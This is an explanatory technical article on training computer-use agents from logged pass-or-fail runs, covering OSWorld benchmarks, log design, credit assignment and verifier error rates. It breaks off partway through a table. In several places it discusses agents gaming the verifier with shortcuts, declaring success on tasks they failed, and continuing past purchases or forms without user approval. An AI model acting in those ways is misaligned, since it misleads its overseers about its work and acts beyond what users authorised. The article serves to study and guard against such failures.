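# Training computer-use agents from logged pass-or-fail runs: filtered behavioural cloning, DPO and GRPO compared

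## Computer-use agents, their logs and pass-or-fail rewards

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks on a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. It uses the same windows and menus as a person, so the software needs no special interface. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, a general model that accepts images as well as text, and training it further on computer tasks.

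Much of the data for that further training comes from agents' own attempts. A developer can store each attempt in full, and a checking program can mark the result as a pass or a fail. Several methods can use such a log to improve an agent, including filtered behavioural cloning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), but they use different parts of it.

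### One task, from instruction to mark

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of desktop tasks for testing agents, and every task goes through the same stages. One task is "Change the first two paragraphs to double line spacing". First, a configuration file sets up a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one), in this case with a document open in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. The agent then gets the instruction and a screenshot. It writes a brief thought, perhaps that it should select the two paragraphs first, and then an action, such as dragging the mouse between two points on the screen. The machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. A competent agent goes on to open the paragraph settings, choose double spacing, confirm, save and declare the task finished. The system then does any tidying up that the check requires,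 fetches the saved document and runs a script that compares its line spacing with the expected result.

The script checks only the document, so an agent gets the same mark whether it used the menus, used a keyboard shortcut, or spent twenty steps in the wrong dialogue box before finding the right one.

Even this small check can fail correct work, because the two paragraphs have an empty line between them and either spacing is acceptable for that line. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes repairs to the collection by the group that maintains it, gives the task as an example of this problem. A run that the check wrongly fails is a false negative, and one that it wrongly passes is a false positive.

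### States, policies and the objective

The state, sₜ, is the complete condition of the machine at step t: every file, window and running program. The agent never has access to all of it. It gets an observation, oₜ, usually a screenshot. An unsaved document behind a browser window belongs to the state without appearing in the observation. A step is one observation together with the thought and action that answer it. Since the model writes thought and action as one piece of text, a single symbol, aₜ, can stand for both. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt:

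τ = (x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T, R)

Here x is the instruction, T the number of steps and R the mark at the end.

The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. Write θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and hₜ for everything in the run up to and including the screenshot oₜ. The policy is then π_θ(aₜ | hₜ). With the document on the screen it might give 0.7 to dragging across the paragraphs, 0.2 to selecting them from the keyboard and 0.1 to everything else. The agent samples from these probabilities, which is why eight attempts at one task can go eight different ways. The probability that the policy takes all the actions in a run, given the screens it meets, is the product over the steps:

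π_θ(a₁ | h₁) × π_θ(a₂ | h₂) × … × π_θ(a_T | h_T)

Training raises this product for some runs and lowers it for others. The machine's responses also affect which runs occur, but training the agent does not change how software such as LibreOffice responds.

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a finished run achieved the task. It gives a binary reward, R = 1 for a pass and R = 0 for a fail, once, at the end. The aim of training is to maximise the expected reward:

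J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

J(θ) averages R over tasks from a chosen set and over the runs that π_θ produces on them. Because R is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a pass, or the expected pass rate. R is the verifier's mark, so a shortcut, meaning a way of passing the verifier without doing what the task intended, raises J as much as completing the task as intended.

### OSWorld and where scores stand

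OSWorld has 369 tasks, covering web and desktop applications, file handling and workflows that cross several programs. Each task has its own starting configuration and checking script. Xie and colleagues reported that, in the original tests, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%.

The scripts needed a lot of upkeep. The team had spent more than 400 hours on checks before the release, but several institutions still reported some 300 problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, a speed-testing site had dropped the export function that one task depended on, and some instructions were ambiguous. About ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab released the corrected set as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. They mostly repaired faulty tasks by changing the script rather than the instruction, to keep new scores comparable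 with old ones. They concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

At that relaunch, the best system passed about 61% of tasks. A year later, the benchmark was nearly saturated. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official results from 7 August, ranks an agent from the Chinese firm Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. That system wraps a model in extra software and can also run code. The best single model working only through the graphical interface was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. Most entries are based on one pass through the benchmark, so a gap of a point or two means little.

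These tasks are short, though, and the median one takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced a successor with 108 workflows and a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On the new tasks, it scored best of the agents tested and fully completed 20.6%.

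Scores have roughly doubled since then. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 41.7% full completion in the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The highest figure is 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5, which led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page in early December. Snorkel AI is a research partner of the benchmark. Its leaderboard also lists Opus 5 at 31.4% with the same effort setting and doesn't explain the difference. Differences between benchmark versions may be part of the reason. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, and Anthropic's run included further fixes of its own. The state of the art seems to be around 40%, but that figure is not directly comparable with 20.6%. It also leaves out the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had no entry in Steel.dev's table in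 late November.

Some reported OSWorld 2.0 scores are much higher, such as 77.9% for Fable 5.1. These are partial scores, which average the credit earned across a task's checkpoints. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, while the research organisation Epoch AI charts full completion. Full completion is the relevant measure for a log of passes and fails.

The confusion over versions also affects training data. A stored mark belongs to one version of a task and one version of its script, so a developer who merges logs from before and after a repair mixes two definitions of success.

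### Stored runs and live runs

Offline training uses a fixed set of runs, while online training collects new runs from the current policy as training goes on. Separately, data is on-policy if it comes from the policy being trained, and off-policy if it comes from another policy or an older copy of the same one. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logged runs, meaning the model, its version and its sampling settings.

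The online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions overlap but are not the same. If a developer logs a thousand runs from a model and then trains that same model on them, the training is offline, but the data is on-policy for the first update. That update changes the weights, so the runs become slightly off-policy, and more so with each further update. Online training can also become off-policy if slow desktops cause runs to finish several updates after they began.

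A more basic limitation is that an offline log covers only the screens that the behaviour policy reached. If the new policy comes to prefer a menu that no logged run opened, the log has no record of what that menu leads to, whereas opening it on a live desktop would show this in seconds.

However, live desktops are slow and expensive. Each run needs its own virtual machine, and in early cloud setups LibreOffice alone could take a minute to open for the first time. An OSWorld evaluation used to take more than ten hours. XLANG Lab cut this to minutes by renting cloud machines and running up to 50 at once, though the total amount of work is the same. Longer tasks take far more time and money. Steel.dev lists about 40 minutes per task for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on part of OSWorld 2.0, and about $2,750 for one pass through all 108 tasks with the older GPT-5.5.

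Eight runs on each of 108 tasks make 864 runs. At 40 minutes each, they take 576 hours of machine time, or eleven and a half hours on 50 machines, and cost about $22,000 at GPT-5.5's price. An online training method needs a fresh batch like this repeatedly. A laboratory training its own small model would pay much less for the model than it would for a frontier model, but it would still have to run the desktops.

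Developers can easily reuse stored runs. They can try several training methods on the same log, repeat an experiment exactly and inspect the data before training on it. Some logs are public. The maintainers of OSWorld publish the runs behind their verified results, and Yuan and colleagues released theirs for OSWorld 2.0. These runs are useful for studying how agents fail, but they come from the test tasks, so a model trained on them can no longer be evaluated fairly on those tasks.

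### One mark for thirty steps

An OSWorld run averages about 30 steps, but the log has just one pass-or-fail result for the whole run. Working out which steps caused the success or failure is called credit assignment.

Suppose each of 30 steps has an independent 3% chance of a fatal mistake. The run passes with probability 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. A failed run then contains on average 1.5 fatal steps and 28.5 sound ones, but the mark of 0 applies to all of them. A method that made every action in a failed run less likely would mostly discourage good behaviour. In practice, passed runs have the opposite problem, because the agent may have clicked the wrong thing, noticed and undone it. The mark of 1 then applies to the wrong click as well as the correction.

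Longer runs make this worse. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. If 3% of calls went wrong and any error failed the run, an agent making that many calls would pass about six times in 100,000. To pass one time in five, it would need an error rate of about 0.5%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their pass rate, though perhaps not by much. Yuan and colleagues found that agents spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. Full completion fell towards zero on the longest workflows, even where partial scores stayed high.

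OSWorld 2.0 gives credit for an average of 27 checkpoints per task, because a binary mark treats an agent that achieved nothing the same as one that missed only the last verification. The checkpoints still apply to the final state of the machine, so they show which parts of the task are missing but not which step went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) evaluates the run itself, using language models to judge whether the agent met each of more than 2,800 subgoals across some 300 tasks. Dong's reason is that an agent that makes typing errors needs a different remedy from one that misses its clicks, and a check on the final state cannot distinguish them. Ordinary pass-or-fail logs have neither checkpoints nor subgoals, so training methods have to work without them.

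### A log of 24 runs

This example uses a small log of three tasks with eight runs each, all from the same behaviour policy. The instructions resemble ones in OSWorld, and the counts are invented.

| Task | Instruction | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copy a screenshot from the desktop into a document at the cursor | 8 | 0 |
| B | Set the first two paragraphs to double line spacing | 2 | 6 |
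| C | Join two .csv files into one | 0 | 8 |

Ten of the 24 runs passed, so the policy's estimated pass rate is about 42%. With only eight runs per task, an agent that passes C one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs, and an agent that fails A one time in ten has the same chance of passing all eight. The zero for C may also not be the agent's fault. The instruction doesn't specify what to do with the second file's header row, and a script that accepts only one answer would fail every run in which the agent chose another.

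Only B is a mixed group, a set of runs on one task that contains both passes and failures. Filtered behavioural cloning keeps the ten passed runs, eight from A and two from B, and trains the model to reproduce their actions. DPO pairs a passed run, or part of one, with a failed counterpart from the same task and trains the model to favour the passed one, so only B can supply pairs in this log. GRPO compares each run's mark with the average for its task, then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. It too can learn only from B.

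## Turning logged runs into training examples

Counts of passes and failures show which runs a method can use, but training requires the contents of those runs. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that output more or less likely given that input. Much of the material for these examples exists only while the agent is running, so the developer has to decide in advance what to store.

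### What the log has to hold

The NorthCUA Team, at the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes one arrangement in its *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). For each attempt, the system saves the trajectory, the files that the agent produced, the evaluation results and the task details in a single record. It does this before it releases the virtual machine, while a checker can still inspect what the agent left behind. A log that will serve all three training methods needs these fields:

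| Field | What needs it |
|---|---|
| Instruction and task identifier | Every method, and grouping runs by task |
| Starting snapshot of the machine | Repeating the task from the same state |
| Screenshots, in order | The input of each example |
| Thoughts, and actions with coordinates | The output of each example |
| Token IDs and their log-probabilities | Importance ratios in GRPO |
| Model version, temperature and other sampling settings | Identifying the behaviour policy |
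| Reason for stopping | Separating crashes from failures, and balancing stop actions |
| Verifier version and verdict | Filtering, pairing and scoring runs |
| Final files | Marking old runs again after a repair to the script |

In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) record token IDs and log-probabilities as the agent works. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and each has a numeric ID. The IDs are needed as well as the text because the same words can split into tokens in more than one way, and the probabilities belong to the split that the model produced.

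Temperature controls how varied sampling is. A three-way choice with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1.0 becomes roughly 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 at temperature 0.6. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 1.0 to collect training runs and 0.6 for evaluation. Runs from both would have the same model version in the log but come from different behaviour policies.

The verdict needs its own field because an agent can declare success on a task it has failed. The terminal-agent data in *ZGCM-1* (2026) includes a verifier outcome independent of the model's claim to have finished, along with a manifest of where each run came from. The reason for stopping also matters. If the network drops at step 12, the verifier gives a 0, but that 0 is not evidence about the policy. The SeerRay Team's *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose runs are each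 stored with an exception type to identify such cases.

Saving each run's final files takes little effort and lets a developer rescore the run if the scoring script changes. After OSWorld's scripts were repaired, for example, a developer with the saved files could run the new scripts on old runs, at least for tasks where the script reads only files.

### One step as a record

This is how one step of a passed run on task B, the line-spacing task, might look. The values are invented.

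```
run              B-03: task B, third of eight runs
policy           agent-v7, temperature 1.0
stopped because  agent declared success
verifier         spacing-check v2, verdict 1

step             4 of 14
screenshot       B-03/04.png, 1920 x 1080 pixels
thought          Both paragraphs are selected. I will open the
                 Format menu.
action           left_click (0.100, 0.050)
token IDs        8160, 41265, 527, 4183, ...
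log-probs        -0.36, -0.02, -0.01, -0.05, ...
```

The coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, so this click landed on pixel (192, 54). If the training program shrinks the screenshot to 1280 × 720, the same fractions give (128, 36), which is still on the menu. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), on extracting agent runs from video tutorials, uses normalised coordinates for this reason. It also describes keeping the raw model outputs, so that the format can change later without new annotation.

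A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.36 corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The four values shown add up to −0.44, so the policy gave that opening of the thought a probability of about 0.64.

### Cutting a run into single steps

The simplest conversion makes one example per step. The input is the context, cₜ, meaning the part of the history hₜ that the agent actually had in front of it at step t. The output is the thought and action, aₜ, which consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole output is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

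log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) = Σₖ log π_θ(yₖ | cₜ, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Imitation training minimises the negative of this sum, which is the loss for the step. Only the tokens of aₜ count towards the loss. A loss mask marks each of them with a 1 and everything in the context with a 0. The instruction and the screenshots are masked because they come from outside the policy, and learning to predict them would not help the agent choose its next action. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also masks the thoughts and actions of earlier steps. Each of those steps already has its own training example, and without the mask its thoughts and actions would count again in every later example that contained them.

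At 30 steps per run, the log of 24 runs gives 720 examples, 300 of them from the ten passed runs. Even a small set of runs therefore yields many examples, but training is slow because each example includes its own screenshots and history.

### Matching what the agent sees

An agent usually can't keep its whole history in view. *CUA-Gym* (2026) gives the arithmetic for one system, in which a run of 100 steps could grow to about 200,000 tokens, while the model's context was limited to 144,000. Developers have settled on quite different ways to shorten it:

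- The agent in *PRO-CUA* (2026) gets only the latest screenshot.
- EvoCUA keeps the five latest steps in full, with screenshots, thoughts and actions, and compresses everything earlier into a text list of actions.
- ARPO feeds the model up to 15 images in a context of 64,000 tokens.
- The Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, allow 20 screenshots. When the count goes over 20, the software replaces the oldest ten with a fixed line of text and leaves the thoughts and actions in place.

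Each training example should contain the same history the agent would see at that step in use. For step 20 of an EvoCUA run, the input should hold screenshots 16 to 20 and a text list of actions 1 to 15. If the example included all 20 screenshots, the model could learn to look up a file name in screenshot 3, which it would not have at step 20 of a real task.

Training on only the final context of a run creates a less obvious mismatch. It produces one example instead of 30 from a 30-step EvoCUA run, but that context has only screenshots 26 to 30 and a text list of the earlier steps. If the loss covers just the recent steps, the model isn't trained on the first 25. If it covers the old actions as well, the model has to predict the click at step 8 without the screenshot from step 8, which never happens in use. Xue and colleagues instead trained the 32-billion-parameter model OpenCUA-32B on every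 step in its own context, using online reinforcement learning. This did clearly better than GRPO on final contexts, though the change of contexts may not explain the whole gain, because their method also divides each run's advantage by its number of steps.

ARPO avoids the problem because its runs are short. Lu and colleagues evaluated with a limit of 15 steps, so the final context can cover the whole run with 15 images. This does not extend to OSWorld 2.0 workflows, which take hundreds of steps.

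Longer runs can be split into slices, a compromise between one example per run and one per step. Lv and colleagues let the context grow until it has too many screenshots, save it as a training example, then drop the oldest images and continue. In their tests, this cut the time for one training update from 750 seconds to 265. With a window of five screenshots, the 24 runs would give roughly 144 examples rather than 720. The Qwen Team and *CUA-Gym* use similar slices and copy the run's final reward to each one.

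The size of the window affected success only slightly. Lv and colleagues measured 58.9% on OSWorld with five screenshots, 56.4% with one and 56.8% with 15. The differences were much larger on one task they examined more closely, in which the agent had to save every open blog article as a PDF named after its title. It passed seven of eight runs with five screenshots and none with one, eight or 15. With one screenshot, it forgot about the file names, and with eight or more it got stuck in loops. One task proves little, but both kinds of error are plausible reasons to prefer a moderate window.

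### Groups, duplicates and loops

DPO and GRPO both compare runs on the same task, so each logged run needs a key that identifies its task. A safe key combines the instruction, the starting snapshot and the verifier version. The instruction alone is not enough, because double-spacing two paragraphs may be much easier in a plain letter than in a contract full of tables.

Deduplication can destroy these groups. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) describes keeping one run for each combination of code repository, starting version and problem statement. That suits its purpose of rebuilding working environments from old runs, but the same rule would reduce the 24-run log to three runs with nothing to compare. A developer should delete only extra copies of the same run, such as those created when a failed upload is retried. Two separate runs that happen to contain the same actions are both real samples.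 If three of B's six failures were identical and the developer deleted two of them, B's pass rate would rise from 25% to 33% even though the agent had not changed.

Loops are a problem even in passed runs. Xue and colleagues found that models trained on unfiltered successful runs became fragile, and some clicked the same coordinates endlessly. A definition of a loop has to exclude legitimate repetition, such as clicking ten spreadsheet cells in turn. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a single repeated action or a repeating cycle of three to five actions as a loop, but not actions of the same type with different parameters.

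*GUI-CC* (2026), which builds a benchmark from recorded phone use, drops any run that repeats an action more than three times in a row. The SeerRay Team keeps more of the data by removing repeated actions from the training outputs but leaving them in the history. If the agent clicks a frozen menu at steps 6, 7 and 8, then presses Escape at step 9 and tries another route, step 9 remains a training example, and its input includes the repeated clicks. The model then learns to get out of the loop without learning to enter it. Deciding which other steps of a passed run to imitate is a separate task within filtered behavioural cloning.

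### Splitting by task and keeping tests separate

A developer holds out some data to measure progress during training. If the data is split by run, the held-out set will share tasks with the training set. For example, if the developer holds out six of the 24 runs at random, there is about a 94% chance that task B appears in both sets. The model could then do well on the held-out runs by remembering where B's menus are. All runs of a task, and all examples from those runs, should therefore go in the same set.

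Variants of a task also belong on the same side of the split. Zhou and colleagues expand their tasks by changing details such as dates and thresholds, or by replacing the main object while keeping the same app and scenario. A random split of the expanded tasks would put near-copies on both sides. Gains can be much larger on the training tasks than on others. Lu and colleagues drew their training tasks from OSWorld itself and found strong gains on those tasks, but hardly any outside them.

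Training tasks should be checked separately for overlap with public benchmarks. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) compared every task description with the test tasks by shared word sequences and by similarity of meaning. Comparing meaning is necessary because a paraphrase such as "Make the opening two paragraphs double-spaced" shares almost no word sequences with OSWorld's version of the same task.

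Test tasks can leak into training data through more than their instructions, and Xue and colleagues ran three checks on their synthetic tasks. A language model removed instructions equivalent to those in the benchmark. In certain domains, a second filter removed tasks whose applications started with the same settings as in a benchmark task. A third check looked for success conditions and answer files that overlapped with those in the benchmark's scripts. For code, *Terminal-Universe* excludes every task from any repository that appears in the test set SWE-bench Verified. This loses some harmless data but doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. The 24-run log would probably fail such checks, since all three of its tasks resemble OSWorld tasks.

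### Reasoning written after the fact

Human demonstrations record clicks and keystrokes but no thoughts, and runs from other agents may have thoughts in an unsuitable format. Developers often have a language model write the reasoning afterwards. For example, He and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier actions with their reconstructed thoughts, the current screenshot and the person's next action, and asked it for the thought behind that action. Xue and colleagues vary the request by position in the run. They ask for a first thought that restates the goal, middle thoughts that explain what changed on the screen and why the action is needed, and a last thought that gives visual evidence that the task is finished.

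The problem is that the writer already knows which action was taken. *Recon* (2026), on modelling users' behaviour, distinguishes reasoning, which leads to an action, from rationalisation, which starts from the action and constructs an explanation for it. Many explanations can fit the same action. "Line spacing is a paragraph setting, and those are under Format" and "I should look through the menus" both fit the click in the sample record, but only the first would help with a different formatting task. Training on explanations like the second might produce an agent that writes sensible sentences but chooses no better actions.

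Sometimes the writer is also shown the result of the action. In *Learning with Challenges* (2026), the prompt supplies the screens before and after the action and asks for a thought that a good agent could have had before acting. An agent trained on these thoughts may learn to state things it has no way of knowing. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) treats the later screen as useful, because the reason for a click, such as the contents of a submenu, often becomes visible only afterwards. Its method gives this information to the model being trained and filters out unreliable cases. The two views are compatible if the information is about the software, such as what the Format menu contains, because that will be the same next time. This does not apply to details of a single run, such as which folder contained a user's file.

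*GUI-Libra* (2026) also reports plain errors in model-written thoughts, some of which named a different target from the logged coordinates or even chose a different action. It reports that quality varied widely between the models that wrote them. The SeerRay Team checks that the decision follows from the stated observation and plan, and that it matches the logged action exactly. These checks catch contradictions, but a fluent rationalisation can pass both.

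A stricter method lets a model think and act without seeing the logged action, and keeps the thought only if the model's action matches the logged one. *Recon* rules this out for its setting, where the actions are free text. The method looks more practical for desktop agents, since a program can check whether two clicks land on the same button.

It is still unclear how well hindsight reasoning works. He and colleagues turned 312 human runs into 27,000 examples and raised their base model's score by a relative 141%. But for each human step, they also had Claude propose nine actions of its own, with thoughts, from the same screen. Roughly nine in ten examples therefore contain reasoning that came before the action, and nobody executed those actions to see whether they worked.

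For GRPO, the log must also keep the original text. The behaviour policy never sampled the rewritten thought, so the stored log-probabilities don't apply to it.

### How often the examples stop

The model also learns from its training examples when to stop. In EvoCUA, the agent ends a run with a terminate action, marked as success or failure. Xue and colleagues consider the distribution of this action the most critical thing to control in the data. The agent stopped too early when the data had too many success endings, and did not stop at all when it had too few. It learned to recognise failure quickly, but recognising success took careful calibration.

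Ordinary data cleaning can unintentionally upset this balance. The ten passed runs give 300 examples, of which ten, or 3.3%, are success endings. If a filter removes half of the other steps as redundant, that share rises to 6.5%. Runs on impossible tasks also raise the share of failure endings. Xue and colleagues keep only the final thought and the declaration of failure from each such run, so ten runs would add ten examples, all of them failure endings.

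Evaluation software can add stops that the agent never chose. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier work replaced the last action with a declaration of failure when an agent ran out of steps. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, where declaring failure is the correct answer, so the replacement produced undeserved passes. The agent UI-TARS-1.5 scored 23.5% with the replacement and 18.2% without it. In a training log, the same replacement would create passed runs with false endings, so the log should record the model's own last action and give the step limit as the reason for stopping.

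Current agents still make both kinds of mistake, at least outside desktop work. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that coding agents kept testing, searching and editing after producing a correct solution. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), agents chose to stop in 65.6% of runs on the AutoLab benchmark, at a median of 32% of their budget. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not they were still improving.

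Cutting each passed run at the first point where the verifier would accept it might reduce late stopping, but it would also remove the final look at the document, which Xue and colleagues deliberately train their agent to take. A more cautious approach is to compare how each run ended with its verdict on held-out tasks. If the agent declared success but the verdict was 0, it may have stopped too early. If it reached the step limit and the verdict was 1, it had probably finished the task without detecting that it had.

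## Building and checking the verifier

Comparing each run's ending with its verdict helps only if the verdict is right. The verifier that produces the verdicts is usually either a script that inspects the machine's final state or a language model that reads the run.

### Scripts and model judges

A script has to look for the result wherever the application stores it. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generated scripts for 33 desktop applications. They query browsers through their debugging interfaces and LibreOffice through its programming interface, look up settings in the programs' databases, and parse saved files. On task B, the line-spacing task, the script checks the saved document. If the agent set the spacing but never saved, the screen looks right but the file doesn't contain the change, and the developer has to decide whether to count that as a failure. OpenComputer tries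 to save the file before checking it, so an agent that forgets to save usually doesn't fail for that reason.

A model judge doesn't need access to the application, so it also works on live websites and on stored runs whose virtual machines no longer exist, but it depends on what the screenshots show. Wei and colleagues had people label 120 finished runs, then scored the same runs with scripts and with a model judge, using the same checklists. The scripts matched the human labels on 113 runs and the model judge on 95, even though the judge could ask for more screenshots. A serious mistake can be tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones.

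The scripts agreed with people on about 85% of runs before a round of repairs and 94% after it. The judge agreed with people on 79%, so more than half of the scripts' advantage came from debugging. Some visual results are also hard to check with a script. For example, a script can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow and two boxes, but may not be able to detect whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because scripts could not fully check them.

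The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches and is itself an agent. It explores the machine, turns the instruction into a list of requirements, and checks each one using screenshots or read-only queries of files and databases. It never treats the first agent's claim to have finished as proof. It needs only one confirmation from stored data to mark a requirement as met, but two separate refutations to mark it as unmet. If the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains.

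### Generating tasks and checks together

Training sets can need tens of thousands of tasks, too many for people to write a checking script for each by hand. For EvoCUA, Xue and colleagues used a vision-language model to write the tasks and the scripts. The model gets a role and a skill, such as a teacher who has to format lecture slides, along with some files. It writes the instruction, a correct result and the checking code together. The system immediately runs the code on an isolated machine and returns any errors and output files to the model, which revises the code until it works and passes quality checks.

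A verifier script can run without errors and still give wrong verdicts. Xue and colleagues therefore have a reference agent attempt the tasks, then compare the script's pass rate with that of a separate model that judges the runs. Where the two rates differ widely, people inspect some of the tasks. If the script was at fault, the team changes the generation process.

If the same model writes both the solution and the script, the script may check for traces of that model's method. For example, if the model solved task B by applying a paragraph style called "Double", a script that checks for that style name would fail an agent that set the spacing from a menu.

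*CUA-Gym* addresses this by dividing the work between two coding agents. The Generator writes one program that sets up the starting state and another that produces a correct final state, and runs them on separate virtual machines. The Discriminator writes the scoring script. An information barrier keeps it from opening the Generator's programs or working folder, so it has only the task description, general notes on the application and a restricted view of the two machines. A third agent, the Orchestrator, accepts the task when five conditions hold:

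- The setup program runs without errors.
- The solution program runs without errors.
- The script gives the correct final state a score of 1.
- It gives the starting state a score of 0.
- It contains no forbidden patterns, such as awarding points because a file exists without checking its contents.

The system discards a task that does not meet all five after five rounds.

Two states are a weak test, though. A script that looked for any double-spaced paragraph would score task B's two states correctly, but it would also pass an agent that double-spaced the entire document. CUA-Gym therefore added two filters. A panel of language models examined each task and rejected about 3,100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest several times, and CUA-Gym removed another 1,278 that the model never solved or that were trivial. At this stage the system also compared the script's average score with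 a model judge's and sent tasks with large differences back for repair. The paper reports 32,112 surviving tasks, while the *CUA-Gym* project page lists 32,122.

Comparing averages, as both systems do, can hide errors. If the script passes the first four of eight runs and the judge passes the last four, both averages are 50%, but the two disagree on every run. Comparing the verdicts run by run would reveal this without any extra data.

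Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, use three verifiers to select training data for a family of Microsoft web agents, and a run must pass all three. The first checks correctness. On sandboxed copies of services such as email and calendars, the system compares the database before and after the run, row by row, and a language model then judges whether the changes are exactly the intended ones. If the task is only to find information, the system compares the agent's answer with a stored one. On live websites, where the databases are inaccessible, a model judge scores the run against a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, and the run must score at least 0.8 out of 1.

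Another judge checks for loops and unnecessary actions and rates efficiency from 1 to 5, and a run needs at least a 4 to pass. The remaining verifier covers critical points, where the agent should consult the user before it acts, such as a purchase the user has not authorised or a form that needs personal details the user has not given. The system rejects any run that continues past a critical point without approval.

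Requiring a run to pass all three verifiers keeps out more bad runs but also rejects more good ones. If each verifier wrongly rejected 10% of good runs, independently of the others, together they would reject 27%. On live websites, a pass also doesn't guarantee that the agent completed the task, because the rubric score measures how well it carried out the steps. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall can get full credit. That run may be worth imitating even though the user didn't get the product.

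### Measured error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that a verifier passes. The false-negative rate is the share of truly successful runs that it fails. The table gives both for several verifiers of computer-use agents:

| Verifier | Measured by | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass model judge, OSWorld | Sun and colleagues | 27.9% | 25.0% |
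| Generated script, OSWorld | Same | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| VeriCUA, OSWorld | Same | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| WebVoyager's judge, two sets of web runs | Rosset and colleagues | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge, same runs | Same | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier, same runs | Same | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Sun and colleagues used the benchmark's official scripts as the standard and counted abstentions as fails. On two other benchmarks, for phones and scientific software, the model judge and the generated scripts wrongly passed 15% to 25% of failed runs. The generated scripts follow Xue and colleagues' approach, but these figures may not apply to scripts that passed EvoCUA's spot checks. Some of the false positives may come from errors in the official scripts. When Sun and colleagues had another model review suspected errors in the reference labels, its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 63% of cases.

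The web figures come from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which used human labels. The paper's Universal Verifier is the rubric judge used for Fara-1.5. It writes the rubric before it has access to the run, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in one step tailors the criteria to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Fara-1.5 uses the verifier's process score, which had higher false-positive rates of 4% and 20%.

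A stronger model does not necessarily make a judge reliable. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut false positives on the first set from 45% to 10%, but raised false negatives from 24% to 44%. Human labels can also be wrong. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs from another dataset that people had marked as successful, and considered eight to be failures.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs officially marked as failures on five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the evaluator rejected its work. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken, as with an OSWorld task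 that called for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

Wrong verdicts made up 17.5% of the failures from OSWorld and 21.7% of those from WebArena, where text matching rejected good answers. The reviewers found none among 24 failures from WorkArena, which checks database records. The sample from each benchmark was small. When reviewing without screenshots, one model found eight false negatives instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

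The 10.7% is a share of the runs marked as fails, so it is not a false-negative rate. Suppose that all of an agent's passes are correct and that 10.7% of its fails are really successes. The verifier would then miss about 10% of true successes if the agent passes half its runs, and 49% if it passes a tenth. The audit included no passed runs, so it can't measure false positives. Dong and colleagues say that an audit of passed runs has yet to be done.

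### How clean the kept runs are

Even a fairly accurate verifier can produce a poor training set if the agent rarely succeeds. Let s be the true success rate, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. The share of kept runs that are true successes is:

s(1 − β) / [s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α]

The share of rejected runs that are true successes is:

sβ / [sβ + (1 − s)(1 − α)]

With α at 5% and β at 10%, 1,000 runs divide as follows:

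| | s = 10% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
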